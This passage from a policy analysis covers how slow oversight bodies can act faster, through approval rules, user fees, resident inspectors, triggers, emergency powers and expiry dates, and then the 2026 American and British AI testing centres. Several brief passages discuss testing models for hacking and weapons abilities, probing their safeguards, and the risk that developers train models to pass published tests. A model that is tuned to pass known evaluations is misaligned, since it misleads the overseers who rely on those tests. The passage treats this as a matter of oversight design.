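ph > (1 − p)b

If one activity in twenty is dangerous, the monthly harm from a dangerous activity has to be more than 19 times the monthly benefit from a safe one.

This assumes that the harm stays constant. If it doubles every four months and the benefits stay level, the total harm over a 13-month delay is nearly four times as large, and requiring approval results in a smaller total loss once the initial monthly harm is about five times the monthly benefit. A slow body therefore has a better case for requiring approval when a hazard grows quickly, unless the benefits grow as fast. The calculation leaves out wrong decisions and people who ignore the rule.

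### Thalidomide and the 60-day clock

A government can also combine the two rules by making an applicant wait for a fixed time and then letting the activity go ahead if the oversight body has not objected. American drug law worked this way from 1938 to 1962. A company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 60 days to object. If the agency did nothing, the company could start selling the drug.

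In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a German sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. About two dozen countries already allowed it, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. The FDA gave the application to a chemist, a pharmacologist and a medical officer. The medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had been at the agency for a month, and this was the second application she had reviewed. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) quotes her recalling that her supervisors thought it "a very easy one".

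Kelsey needed to show that the drug was unsafe to refuse it outright, and Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* recounts that she had no data to prove it. But she thought Merrell's evidence of safety was poor, and a request for more information restarted the review period. FDA historian John Swann told WTOP that this happened several times because Kelsey kept asking for evidence.

In November 1961, about 14 months after Merrell applied, the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide because doctors had linked it to severe birth defects. More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with deformities. Fourteen months is about seven 60-day periods, so keeping the drug out of American pharmacies depended on a new employee repeatedly finding grounds to object, under what FDA historians call constant pressure from Merrell. If the office had been too busy to answer in time, the drug would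 have gone on sale without anyone deciding to approve it.

The rule also had a large gap, because the 1938 law let companies distribute unapproved drugs for testing. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of 'Thalidomide Babies'* explains that the law left this testing almost unsupervised. Merrell gave about 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to more than a thousand American doctors while Kelsey was still reviewing the drug. At least 17 affected children were born in the United States.

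In October 1962, Congress stopped allowing new drugs to go on sale just because a review deadline had passed. It also required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and gave the FDA 180 days to evaluate the evidence. Congress made a similar change for new industrial chemicals in 2016, and reviews of those chemicals have often overrun their 90-day limit since. A company may still begin testing a drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the FDA objects. This is probably a sensible compromise, because a first trial exposes far fewer people than a product on sale.

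Once drugs required approval, slow reviews harmed patients. Olson (2002) puts the average time to review and approve a new drug at about two and a half years between 1980 and 1992, and describes growing complaints from AIDS activists, other patients and drug companies. Under the old rule, a shortage of reviewers would have let unsafe drugs through, but under the approval requirement it kept useful ones off the market.

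### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

An advisory body can also benefit from a default rule if someone else makes people wait for its advice. In 1973 biologists learned to splice DNA from other organisms into bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone the experiments the group found most worrying, and that October the National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. Its members had other jobs, met a few times a year and could only advise the NIH director. Its formal design was much like that of the biosecurity board that NIH later left idle for years.

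The important difference was the rules NIH issued in June 1976, which the committee had helped to write. They banned a few kinds of experiment, set laboratory precautions for the rest, and covered every institution that took NIH money for this research. A university that broke them could lose its grants. Scientists with an unusual experiment had to wait for the committee's decision, so they had a reason to send it full proposals and to complain if it was slow. The pressure to answer came from these applicants rather than from a duty to reply, which makes officials answer advice.

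The part-time committee also avoided a backlog, even as the field grew rapidly, because only a small share of cases reached it. Local biosafety committees handled routine experiments. As evidence accumulated that the research was safer than Berg's group had feared, NIH relaxed the rules from 1978 onwards and eventually exempted most of the research.

Waiting also put researchers at a disadvantage here. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria took its experiment to Porton Down, a British defence laboratory, because it could not get a sufficiently secure laboratory at home. Its rival Genentech, a young company with no NIH money, used chemically made DNA, which the restrictions on human genes did not cover, and succeeded first.

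The rules did not cover Genentech. Congress considered several bills in 1977 to extend them to industry but passed none, so companies complied voluntarily. The rules were also hard to apply abroad. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, gave genetically altered bone marrow cells to two patients, one in Italy and one in Israel, without his university's approval, and NIH could only punish him afterwards.

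Approving a project at the start also gives an oversight body little information about what happens later. The committee had reviewed the gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in which an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in September 1999. NIH then found that researchers using the same type of virus had promptly reported to it only 39 of 691 serious adverse events.

The committee's record is good evidence that a default rule can keep a part-time body busy and its advice respected. It is much weaker evidence that such a body catches dangerous work, because the early experiments turned out to be fairly harmless.

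### User fees and review deadlines

When drugs need approval before sale, a shortage of reviewers hurts companies as well as patients, so companies may be willing to pay for more reviewers. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies began paying the FDA a fee for each application, as well as yearly fees on their factories and products. In return, the agency agreed to performance goals. By 2008 its goals were to decide 90 per cent of ordinary applications within 10 months and to decide on priority drugs, which may offer a real advance in treatment, within six. No law made the agency meet these goals, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. A missed date also no longer puts a drug on sale, as it did in 1960.

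In the queue described earlier, fees let staff complete more reviews as more applications arrive, which is roughly what happened. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Food And Drug Administration* (2002) that between 1993 and 2001 the reviewing staff grew from about 1,300 to 2,300. Fees' share of review spending rose from 7 per cent to nearly half, and the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months to 14. These times are longer than the goals because they include every round of review and the months a company spends answering objections.

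The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) reports that FDA drug reviews took an average of more than 29 months in 1992, and that the median is now 12 months for standard drugs and 8 for priority drugs. The Chamber is a business lobby arguing for renewal, but its figures are consistent with the auditors'. Reviews had averaged about two and a half years throughout the 1980s, so the fees and deadlines probably caused much of the fall.

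The improvement was uneven. Approval times for standard drugs with an entirely new active ingredient rose from about 13 months in 1998 to 20 in 2001. Times for biologics, such as vaccines and blood products, varied between 12 and 32 months, partly because there were few applications.

The fee system drew some money away from the FDA's other work. To collect the fees, the FDA had to maintain its own spending on drug reviews, and because it had trouble calculating that spending, it exceeded the minimum in seven of nine years. Congress also gave it no extra money for pay rises, so it took the money from other activities. Food and medical devices ended up with a smaller share of the budget. GAO also found that the tighter goals had increased reviewers' workload and might have reduced their training and led some to leave.

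Critics worried most about safety. The auditors reported that 1.56 per cent of drugs approved in 1993–96 were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 5.34 per cent of those approved in 1997–2000. The FDA objected that the numbers were too small to compare over such short periods. Between the eight years before the Act and the eight years after it, the rate rose only from 3.10 to 3.47 per cent, which is weak evidence of any change.

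In a *New England Journal of Medicine* study, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs. They found later safety problems, meaning a withdrawal or a severe warning on the label, in 14 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second. The FDA pointed out errors in the data. Carpenter conceded that he and his colleagues had missed four or five warnings, but said the agency's own records were missing some too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15 per cent of 88 drugs and 5 per cent of 226.

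Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so the result depends heavily on how one classifies a handful of cases. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found the link again with a larger set of safety measures. *Time Enough for Safety*, by agency economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, argued that the 2012 study contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables. When they corrected for these, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. The economists had an interest in defending their employer, but Carpenter's first study did contain mistakes, and their objection is specific enough to take seriously.

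Other research suggests that reviewers rush even without a legal deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that December accounted for 15 per cent of drug approvals in the United States and 21 per cent in Europe and Asia, compared with about 8 per cent if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also peaked before Thanksgiving in the United States and before the Lunar New Year in Asia. Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported adverse effects, and the study found no sign that they were more complicated or that companies had timed their applications for these periods.

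Cohen and colleagues could not measure how much patients gained from earlier approval, so they could not say whether the rush did more harm than good. Reports of adverse effects are also a rough measure of harm, because widely used drugs attract more of them. If officials also hurry to finish reviews before a holiday, abolishing the fee deadlines would not end rushed reviews. Letting reviewers extend a deadline for a stated reason would probably be better. The FDA's proposed terms for 2028–32, described in Mondaq's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), include a one-time extension when a company responds to faults found in a factory inspection.

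Deadlines are riskier when they come without extra staff. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. According to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026), limits on the fees the agency can recover enforce the deadline. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that an NRC commissioner told senators the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59. The drug agency received money to hire reviewers along with its deadlines, but the NRC stands to lose money if it is late. This gives it a strong reason to approve the current application, and the lost money would leave it with even fewer people for the next one.

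### Resident inspectors

The NRC is also the best-known example of an agency that permanently stations inspectors at the sites they oversee. In the 1970s its inspectors worked from regional offices and spent about a quarter of their time at power plants. NRC staff acknowledged in a paper that this forced inspectors to put considerable trust in the companies' records. Offshore oil inspectors later did much the same. An inspector who works at the plant every day can see a fault soon after it appears, before anyone records it.

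The commission's predecessor began a trial in June 1974 with two inspectors, who each lived near two reactor sites. The commissioners adopted the approach in 1977, and the first 20 resident inspectors started the next year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* describes how the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 sped up the programme, which reached every operating plant by 1981. GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979) records a plan for 174 residents by the end of fiscal year 1981. Every plant now has at least two resident inspectors.

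Resident inspectors move around a plant without an escort and fetch documents themselves. According to NRC guidance, they also hear safety complaints from workers, make the commission's first assessment of an accident, and sometimes inspect at night or on weekends. A company therefore has less control over what they see than it would with a visitor who had to give notice.

When Congress asked for a report on the programme, it was concerned that a single inspector might not know enough about every technical subject and might lose objectivity through daily contact with the staff. The NRC sent specialists from its regional offices to support the resident inspectors. To reduce the risk of capture, it limits inspectors to seven years at one plant, discourages them from attending social events with plant employees, and requires them to disclose any existing relationships with those employees.

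Rotation also has drawbacks. The commission loses an inspector who knows the plant well, and the inspector may have to move a family and lose money on a house. Early NRC policy listed these drawbacks alongside the benefit of having someone new examine the plant, but gave none of them a fixed weight.

It is hard to measure how much residents improve safety. Nearly all plants received them within about three years, while the industry and the commission were making many other changes because of Three Mile Island. One inspector said in *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) that federal inspectors had made significant findings that the plants had missed. But residents can miss things too. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had resident inspectors during the years when leaking acid ate a large hole in the steel lid of its reactor vessel. When workers found the hole in 2002, only a thin lining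 was left to hold in the pressure.

Resident inspectors are generalists, so they depend on visiting colleagues for help with subjects they do not know well. Nilsen reported in March 2026 that the commission proposed to cut its yearly inspection hours by 40 per cent. Officials said the cuts would spare the residents, but residents would still get less help from visiting colleagues.

### Triggers and stale thresholds

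Seeing a hazard early helps little if the next meeting is months away. A trigger agreed in advance removes that wait.

The threshold for a trigger has to be well below the dangerous level, since protective measures take time. If they take R months to put in place and a capability doubles every d months, the trigger should be no higher than

2^(−R/d) × the dangerous level

If a capability doubles every four months and an oversight body needs 13 months to prepare, the threshold that triggers its response must be about a tenth of the dangerous level. If staff can act within a month, the threshold can be 84 per cent of that level. The interval between measurements adds to the delay, because the capability may pass the threshold just after a test. A slow body therefore needs a lower threshold, which will also catch more harmless cases.

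Stock exchanges have tested triggers repeatedly. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges agreed to halt all trading for an hour if the Dow Jones index of share prices fell 250 points in a day. In 1988 that was a fall of about 12 per cent. By October 1997 share prices had more than tripled, but the exchanges had raised the threshold only to 350 points, or about 4.5 per cent. On 27 October the index fell past that threshold and then a second one at 550 points, so the exchanges closed early with prices down about 7 per cent. In 1998 they switched to percentages and began recalculating the thresholds every quarter.

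The revised system worked as designed in March 2020, when falls of 7 per cent automatically halted trading for 15 minutes on four days. Whether the halts calmed investors is uncertain, because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them. China introduced its own version in January 2016, with a first threshold of 5 per cent, and suspended it within a week, after it had ended trading early on two days. Critics thought investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped.

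The Dow threshold became too easy to trigger because a fixed number of points represented a smaller percentage fall as the index rose. The limits on computing power that some governments use for AI models can have the opposite problem and miss dangerous models, since a developer can improve a model without using more computing power to train it. In both cases, the body chose something easy to measure in place of the harm itself. Switching to percentages was a simple fix for the Dow threshold. The AI limits are harder to fix because there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, so a body may need several thresholds and a fixed date for reviewing them.

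A company that does its own measuring has a reason to test late or gently. Trading halts on stock exchanges avoid this problem because everyone can see share prices.

### Delegated emergency powers

No oversight body can list every emergency in advance, so a legislature can allow one named official to act at once in unlisted emergencies and let others review the decision later. When a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 on 5 January 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded about 171 similar aircraft the next day, long before investigators could explain the accident. On 24 January it approved the inspections that let them fly again.

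The same agency had been much slower with another version of the aircraft. A 737 MAX 8 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and in December an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second MAX 8 crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019 and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China and the European Union had done so.

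An official with emergency powers must be willing to use them. Grounding an aircraft causes immediate, visible losses, while the crash it is meant to prevent might never have happened. An official who acts too readily can also badly damage a company before anyone hears its side. One safeguard is for an emergency order to expire after a few weeks unless the full body confirms it.

### Expiry dates

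An expiry date forces a new decision on whether a rule or power should continue. The FDA's authority to collect drug fees expires every five years, next on 30 September 2027. The agency relies on the money, so Congress treats renewal as a bill it must pass. Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026) describes how legislators and companies use the bill to settle other problems in drug regulation.

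The Act's expiry date helped correct a fault in the original law. Under the first two versions, the FDA could not spend fees on some monitoring of drugs already on sale, although faster approval arguably made that monitoring more important. The 2002 renewal allowed this spending, and the agency planned to spend about $71 million on it over the next five years. Congress took two renewals to make the change, but it might have taken longer without an expiry date, since legislatures seldom reopen a law unless they have to.

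A regulated industry can also use a renewal deadline to influence its regulator. The FDA negotiates its performance goals with the drug industry before Congress votes, and it needs the industry's support for the bill that funds much of its drug reviewing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that reviews would slow down if Congress missed the deadline.

The effect of an expiry date depends on what expires. When a licence expires, the activity stops until someone renews the licence, but a restricted activity starts again when the restriction expires. If the oversight body's own authority or funding expires, opponents can weaken the body just by doing nothing, so a fixed end date is much safer for a licence or an emergency order than for the body itself.

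### Matching features to causes

Each feature addresses only one or two of the reasons weak oversight bodies are slow, so a government needs to know what is slowing a particular body before choosing which features to adopt.

| Feature | Cause it addresses | Strength of evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval required before an activity starts | Low standing, and advice nobody has to act on | Moderate: thalidomide and the DNA committee are clear cases, but not controlled comparisons | Benefits arrive late, and some work moves outside the rule |
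| Earmarked fees with deadlines | Shortage of money and staff | Good for faster drug reviews, disputed for safety | Rushed decisions, neglect of work without fees, dependence on industry |
| Resident inspectors | Poor access to information | Limited: a convincing mechanism, but no good comparison group | Salaries, rotation and the risk of capture |
| Triggers | Infrequent meetings | Good that they act on time, uncertain that they reduce harm | False alarms, and thresholds that go stale |
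| Delegated emergency powers | Infrequent meetings | Limited: the two Boeing cases point in opposite directions | Mistaken orders, or an official who does not act |
| Expiry dates | Low standing | Limited: one well-documented law | Lapses, and regular openings for lobbyists |

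## The American and British AI testing centres

In November 2023 the American and British governments each set up a centre to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Both centres are advisory bodies that can tell officials and companies what a model can do, but they cannot make a company hand over a model, change it or keep it off the market.

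The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026.

### Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce

The British centre grew out of a small expert taskforce on AI, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. He reported directly to the prime minister, as Kate Bingham had done at the Vaccine Taskforce. The government named the body the Frontier AI Taskforce that September.

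The Taskforce also had a deadline of sorts, because Sunak was to host an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. By then Hogarth had recruited researchers from universities and AI companies. At the summit, the government made the Taskforce a permanent institute within its science and technology department.

The £100 million was a very small mobilisation, less than 1 per cent of what Britain expected to spend on the Vaccine Taskforce's work. Britain broke up the Vaccine Taskforce once the emergency had passed, but it made the AI taskforce permanent within months, and the Labour government elected in 2024 kept it.

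### Six figures for the American budget

The American centre started with far less money. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the bureau that Lyman Briggs ran while he chaired the Uranium Committee. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reports that lawmakers set aside $55 million for NIST's AI research in fiscal 2026, including up to $10 million for the centre. The centre received $10 million in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

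Politicians and researchers quote at least five other figures for the centre's budget. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of how many people each sum would pay for. It uses costs published in May 2026 by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, which estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year. Adding its allowances for overheads, contracts and computing brings this to about $454,000.

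| Yearly sum | What it refers to | Staff it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Money from Congress for fiscal 2026 | 22 |
| About $15 million | The same money plus half of a two-year loan | 33 |
| $20 million | Limit in a House bill, H.R. 9363 | 44 |
| $27 million | President's request for fiscal 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for doing all the assigned work | 185 |
| About $100 million | Representative Jay Obernolte's suggestion | 220 |

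The $10 million loan came from a federal fund for modernising technology and was spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The president's request consists of an $11 million base and $16 million for expansion. IFP notes that officials prepared it before the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, two models that were much better at hacking than their predecessors.

H.R. 9363 would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency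 we need* gives another reason for the low figure, a House rule that capped the authorisation at $20 million.

IFP's estimate is the only one of the six with published workings. IFP listed the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives the centre and worked out the staff each would need. For $26 million, a limited centre could run basic tests on new models but would neglect many secondary tasks. For the full $84 million, the centre could test more models more often and work closely with the intelligence agencies. IFP wants a larger centre, and some of the tasks are not oversight, such as promoting American technical standards abroad, so a government that wanted only safety testing could spend less.

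Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026 without a new budget. A stopgap law funded the government until 11 December, and Neenan (2026) thought Congress might need another (*Senate GOP Appropriators Would Provide $40 Million for ReConnect in 2027*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST as part of a bill worth about $81 billion. But the committee's bills are only proposals, and in mid-November its chair had not announced when members would debate them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

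Stopgap laws generally continue the previous year's spending and forbid new activities, so the centre's $16 million expansion has to wait. The two-year loan has also ended, so unless some of that money is left over, the centre has about a third less to spend than in fiscal 2026. If its capacity fell by the same share, and its staff had been busy more than two-thirds of the time, they would now receive more work than they could finish.

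### Why the British budget is six or eight times larger

Transformer wrote in July 2026 that the British institute had "almost six times" the American centre's funding. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put the American budget in November at about an eighth of the British one. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80–90 million a year, since six times $15 million is $90 million and eight times $10 million is $80 million. The ratios differ because Transformer counted the loan in the American budget and the Associated Press did not. The loan covered the period up to the end of September, so each ratio was about right when it was published.

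Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as the American centre. On those figures, AISI spends up to twice as much per employee, which could pay for better salaries or more computing power. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House science committee in July that the experts who test models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that the American centre would benefit from more resources.

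IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of government spending. This looks too high, because American federal spending is only about four times total British public spending. The same share would be nearer $350 million, which is still more than thirty times what Congress provides.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed the American centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he took over. Burns had been a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has served as acting director, so the centre's leader also has a large organisation to run, as Briggs did in 1939.

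During these months the government made its most important decisions so far about particular AI models. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which formally made the decision on Mythos and Fable. But according to Transformer, the outcome depended on a struggle between people with access to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles; the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent; and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the president's AI adviser.

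The centre had some involvement. Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities and later held technical meetings with Anthropic, and his staff seem to have tested the model a few days before it went offline. Transformer concludes that these tests had little influence on the decision. Its account relies partly on unnamed sources and on reporting by Politico, and nobody outside the government can compare the test results with what officials decided. The tests may have confirmed what everyone in the discussion already believed. Still, the centre had good access to the model and some of the best technical staff in Washington, and more access or more such staff would probably not have got its director into the officials' discussions.

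IFP describes similar improvisation in the spring, after Mythos and GPT-5.5 appeared. The White House quickly assembled a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an unplanned meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends American infrastructure against hackers still had no access to Mythos. IFP blames this mostly on a lack of capacity, but giving another federal agency access to a model depends more on agreement than on money.

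### The halt to published evaluations

The centre used to publish reports on the models it tested, including an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on 1 May 2026. In June the administration told it to stop publishing its findings, according to press reports cited in a letter from Republican Senator Ted Budd's office (2026). Members of Congress were asking for an explanation in August, and in November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

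The administration has explained little in public, but it has a reasonable case for some secrecy. A detailed report on a model's hacking skills can show criminals which model to use and which safeguards fail. It can also reveal the tests, which developers could then train their models to pass. Some of the best tests draw on secret knowledge of real attacks or weapons. An executive order of 2 June 2026 therefore told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the infrastructure agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

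Budd accepted that the NSA's expertise was needed and that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American technology. But he asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers improve their tests, and that the centre's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that treating AI mainly as a matter of national security pushes aside its risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights, which intelligence agencies are not well placed to judge.

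The halt was not total. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, released on 16 June, after the first reports of the halt. One example does not establish a policy, but a centre that published only on foreign models would leave the public least informed about the models Americans use most. Such a policy would also be hard to justify on security grounds alone, since a report on a dangerous Chinese model that anyone can download is at least as useful to a criminal as a report on an American one.

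Companies now publish some of the work. On 28 October the AI company Scale released DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The test is useful, but Scale is an awkward substitute for a public tester because Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 per cent of the company in 2025.

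A government could publish a model's overall test results and keep the methods secret, much as the biosecurity board first suggested for the bird flu papers. When AISI reported on its Zero Energy tests, it disclosed the success rates, the conditions and even a configuration mistake. If officials publish nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether the secrecy protects the public or just a company or a minister.

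### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, about when Burns lost his job. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the president's staff made decisions about AI.

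In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff will soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Supporters reply that a centre close to the president would be more prominent and might get more money.

The supporters have a point, because officials decided what to do about Mythos largely in the White House, where the centre had little influence. Vannevar Bush's direct access to Roosevelt likewise did more for the atomic programme than any of the Uranium Committee's reports. But an arrangement with no basis in law does not protect the centre from vacancies or abolition. The next president, or this one after an unwelcome finding, could end the arrangement at will.

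Bush also wanted the same thing as the president he advised, but a testing centre sometimes has to report that a model the president wants to promote is dangerous. In 2020 the Food and Drug Administration resisted pressure from Trump over vaccine safety data. Three officials working down the corridor from his staff would have found that much harder. Congress could reduce the risk from such pressure by requiring the centre to send its findings to Congress and the White House at the same time, as it did with NASA's safety panel after the Columbia accident.

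The centre's official duties already conflict. NIST asks it to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but also to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The Minerals Management Service had a similar conflict between safety and oil revenue. The wording dates from the first renaming. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes Lutnick promising that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The second renaming seems to have changed little except the vocabulary. It followed an executive order of 29 September in which Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The change may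 cause confusion, since researchers use the term for AI that surpasses people at every mental task.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the force answers to the president and Wiles.

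The Force has much higher standing than the testing centre. Its members include the vice-president and the defence secretary, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, so the people who hear its advice can act on it. It must also report within 120 days on the risks of AI, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. That is fast for a government report, but at recent rates the length of task AI models can complete will about double in that time.

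In other ways the Force resembles the committees it was presumably meant to improve on. Its four leaders all have other demanding jobs, and none comes from the testing centre. Its purpose is also mixed, since Trump wants it to keep America ahead in AI as well as to protect Americans. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing that gives the Force a role in enforcing the safety accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September.

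The Force's most useful work may be advising whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards, a question in its reported charter. This duty would give the testing centre information that companies now share only voluntarily. But the Force can only recommend it, and Democrats in Congress have complained that a task force is no substitute for enforceable rules.

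### What AISI found in 2026

The British institute continued to publish throughout 2026. Its revised doubling time for AI hacking skills and its Zero Energy results gave British officials, and anyone else who read them, recent measurements to base decisions on, though they did not reduce the hazard by themselves.

AISI also looks for weaknesses in models' safeguards. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the American centre found. Reporting weaknesses to developers may be the quickest way to reduce a hazard, because the developer can repair them before release without waiting for a minister or a new law.

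The count of vulnerabilities is weaker evidence about the American centre than it appears, because companies write the reports and decide what to include. Some American findings may be secret, or may have reached the developers without public credit. The reports also cover only a few models, all from a year in which the American centre kept losing its leaders. AISI probably found more, since it had several times the staff and money, but how much more is unknown.

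AISI is better connected to its own government too. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as interim director. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre and advises regulators, some of which have the powers it lacks. This makes it a little like the National Transportation Safety Board, whose advice is influential partly because a regulator can turn it into an order.

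These links have not given AISI any power over developers. Its Zero Energy tests used models with their safeguards switched off, which outsiders can normally get only with the company's help. A company can also decide which models to show, how long testers have with them and whether to share its own test results. AISI therefore has a reason not to offend the companies it tests, much as the American supervisors of investment banks had to worry that a bank would leave their voluntary programme. Nearly all the leading Western developers are American, so if the US government restricted a model, British testers could lose access even if the company wanted to help them.

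### Voluntary access and proposals to make it compulsory

The American centre gets access in much the same way, through agreements it signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the details of the three later agreements from its website without explanation, so the public cannot check what the companies have promised.

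The June executive order proposed a more regular arrangement, in which developers of the most capable models could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licences or approval, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Thirty days is enough to run existing tests but far too short to build something like Zero Energy, so the window would most help a centre that prepares its tests in advance.

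Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would make access compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA each covered model, with information about its training and safety tests, before its first release and after any substantial change. The agency would have 30 days to review the model and could take another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release.

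But the bill also lets a developer release a model if the government misses its deadline. American drug law had a similar default rule until 1962, which is why keeping thalidomide off the market depended on Frances Kelsey's repeated objections. If the NSA had too few reviewers, dangerous models would reach the public without anyone deciding that they should. The rule would stop an understaffed agency from holding up safe models indefinitely, but it makes sense only if Congress also pays for enough reviewers.

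An earlier draft bill by Obernolte and his Democratic colleague Lori Trahan would use private auditors instead. It would move the centre out of NIST and let it license the firms that audit AI models. A developer would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. This would spread the work among more people and give the centre a legal power for the first time. The auditors might still be reluctant to criticise companies that pay them, so the bill's effect would depend on how readily the centre withdrew licences.

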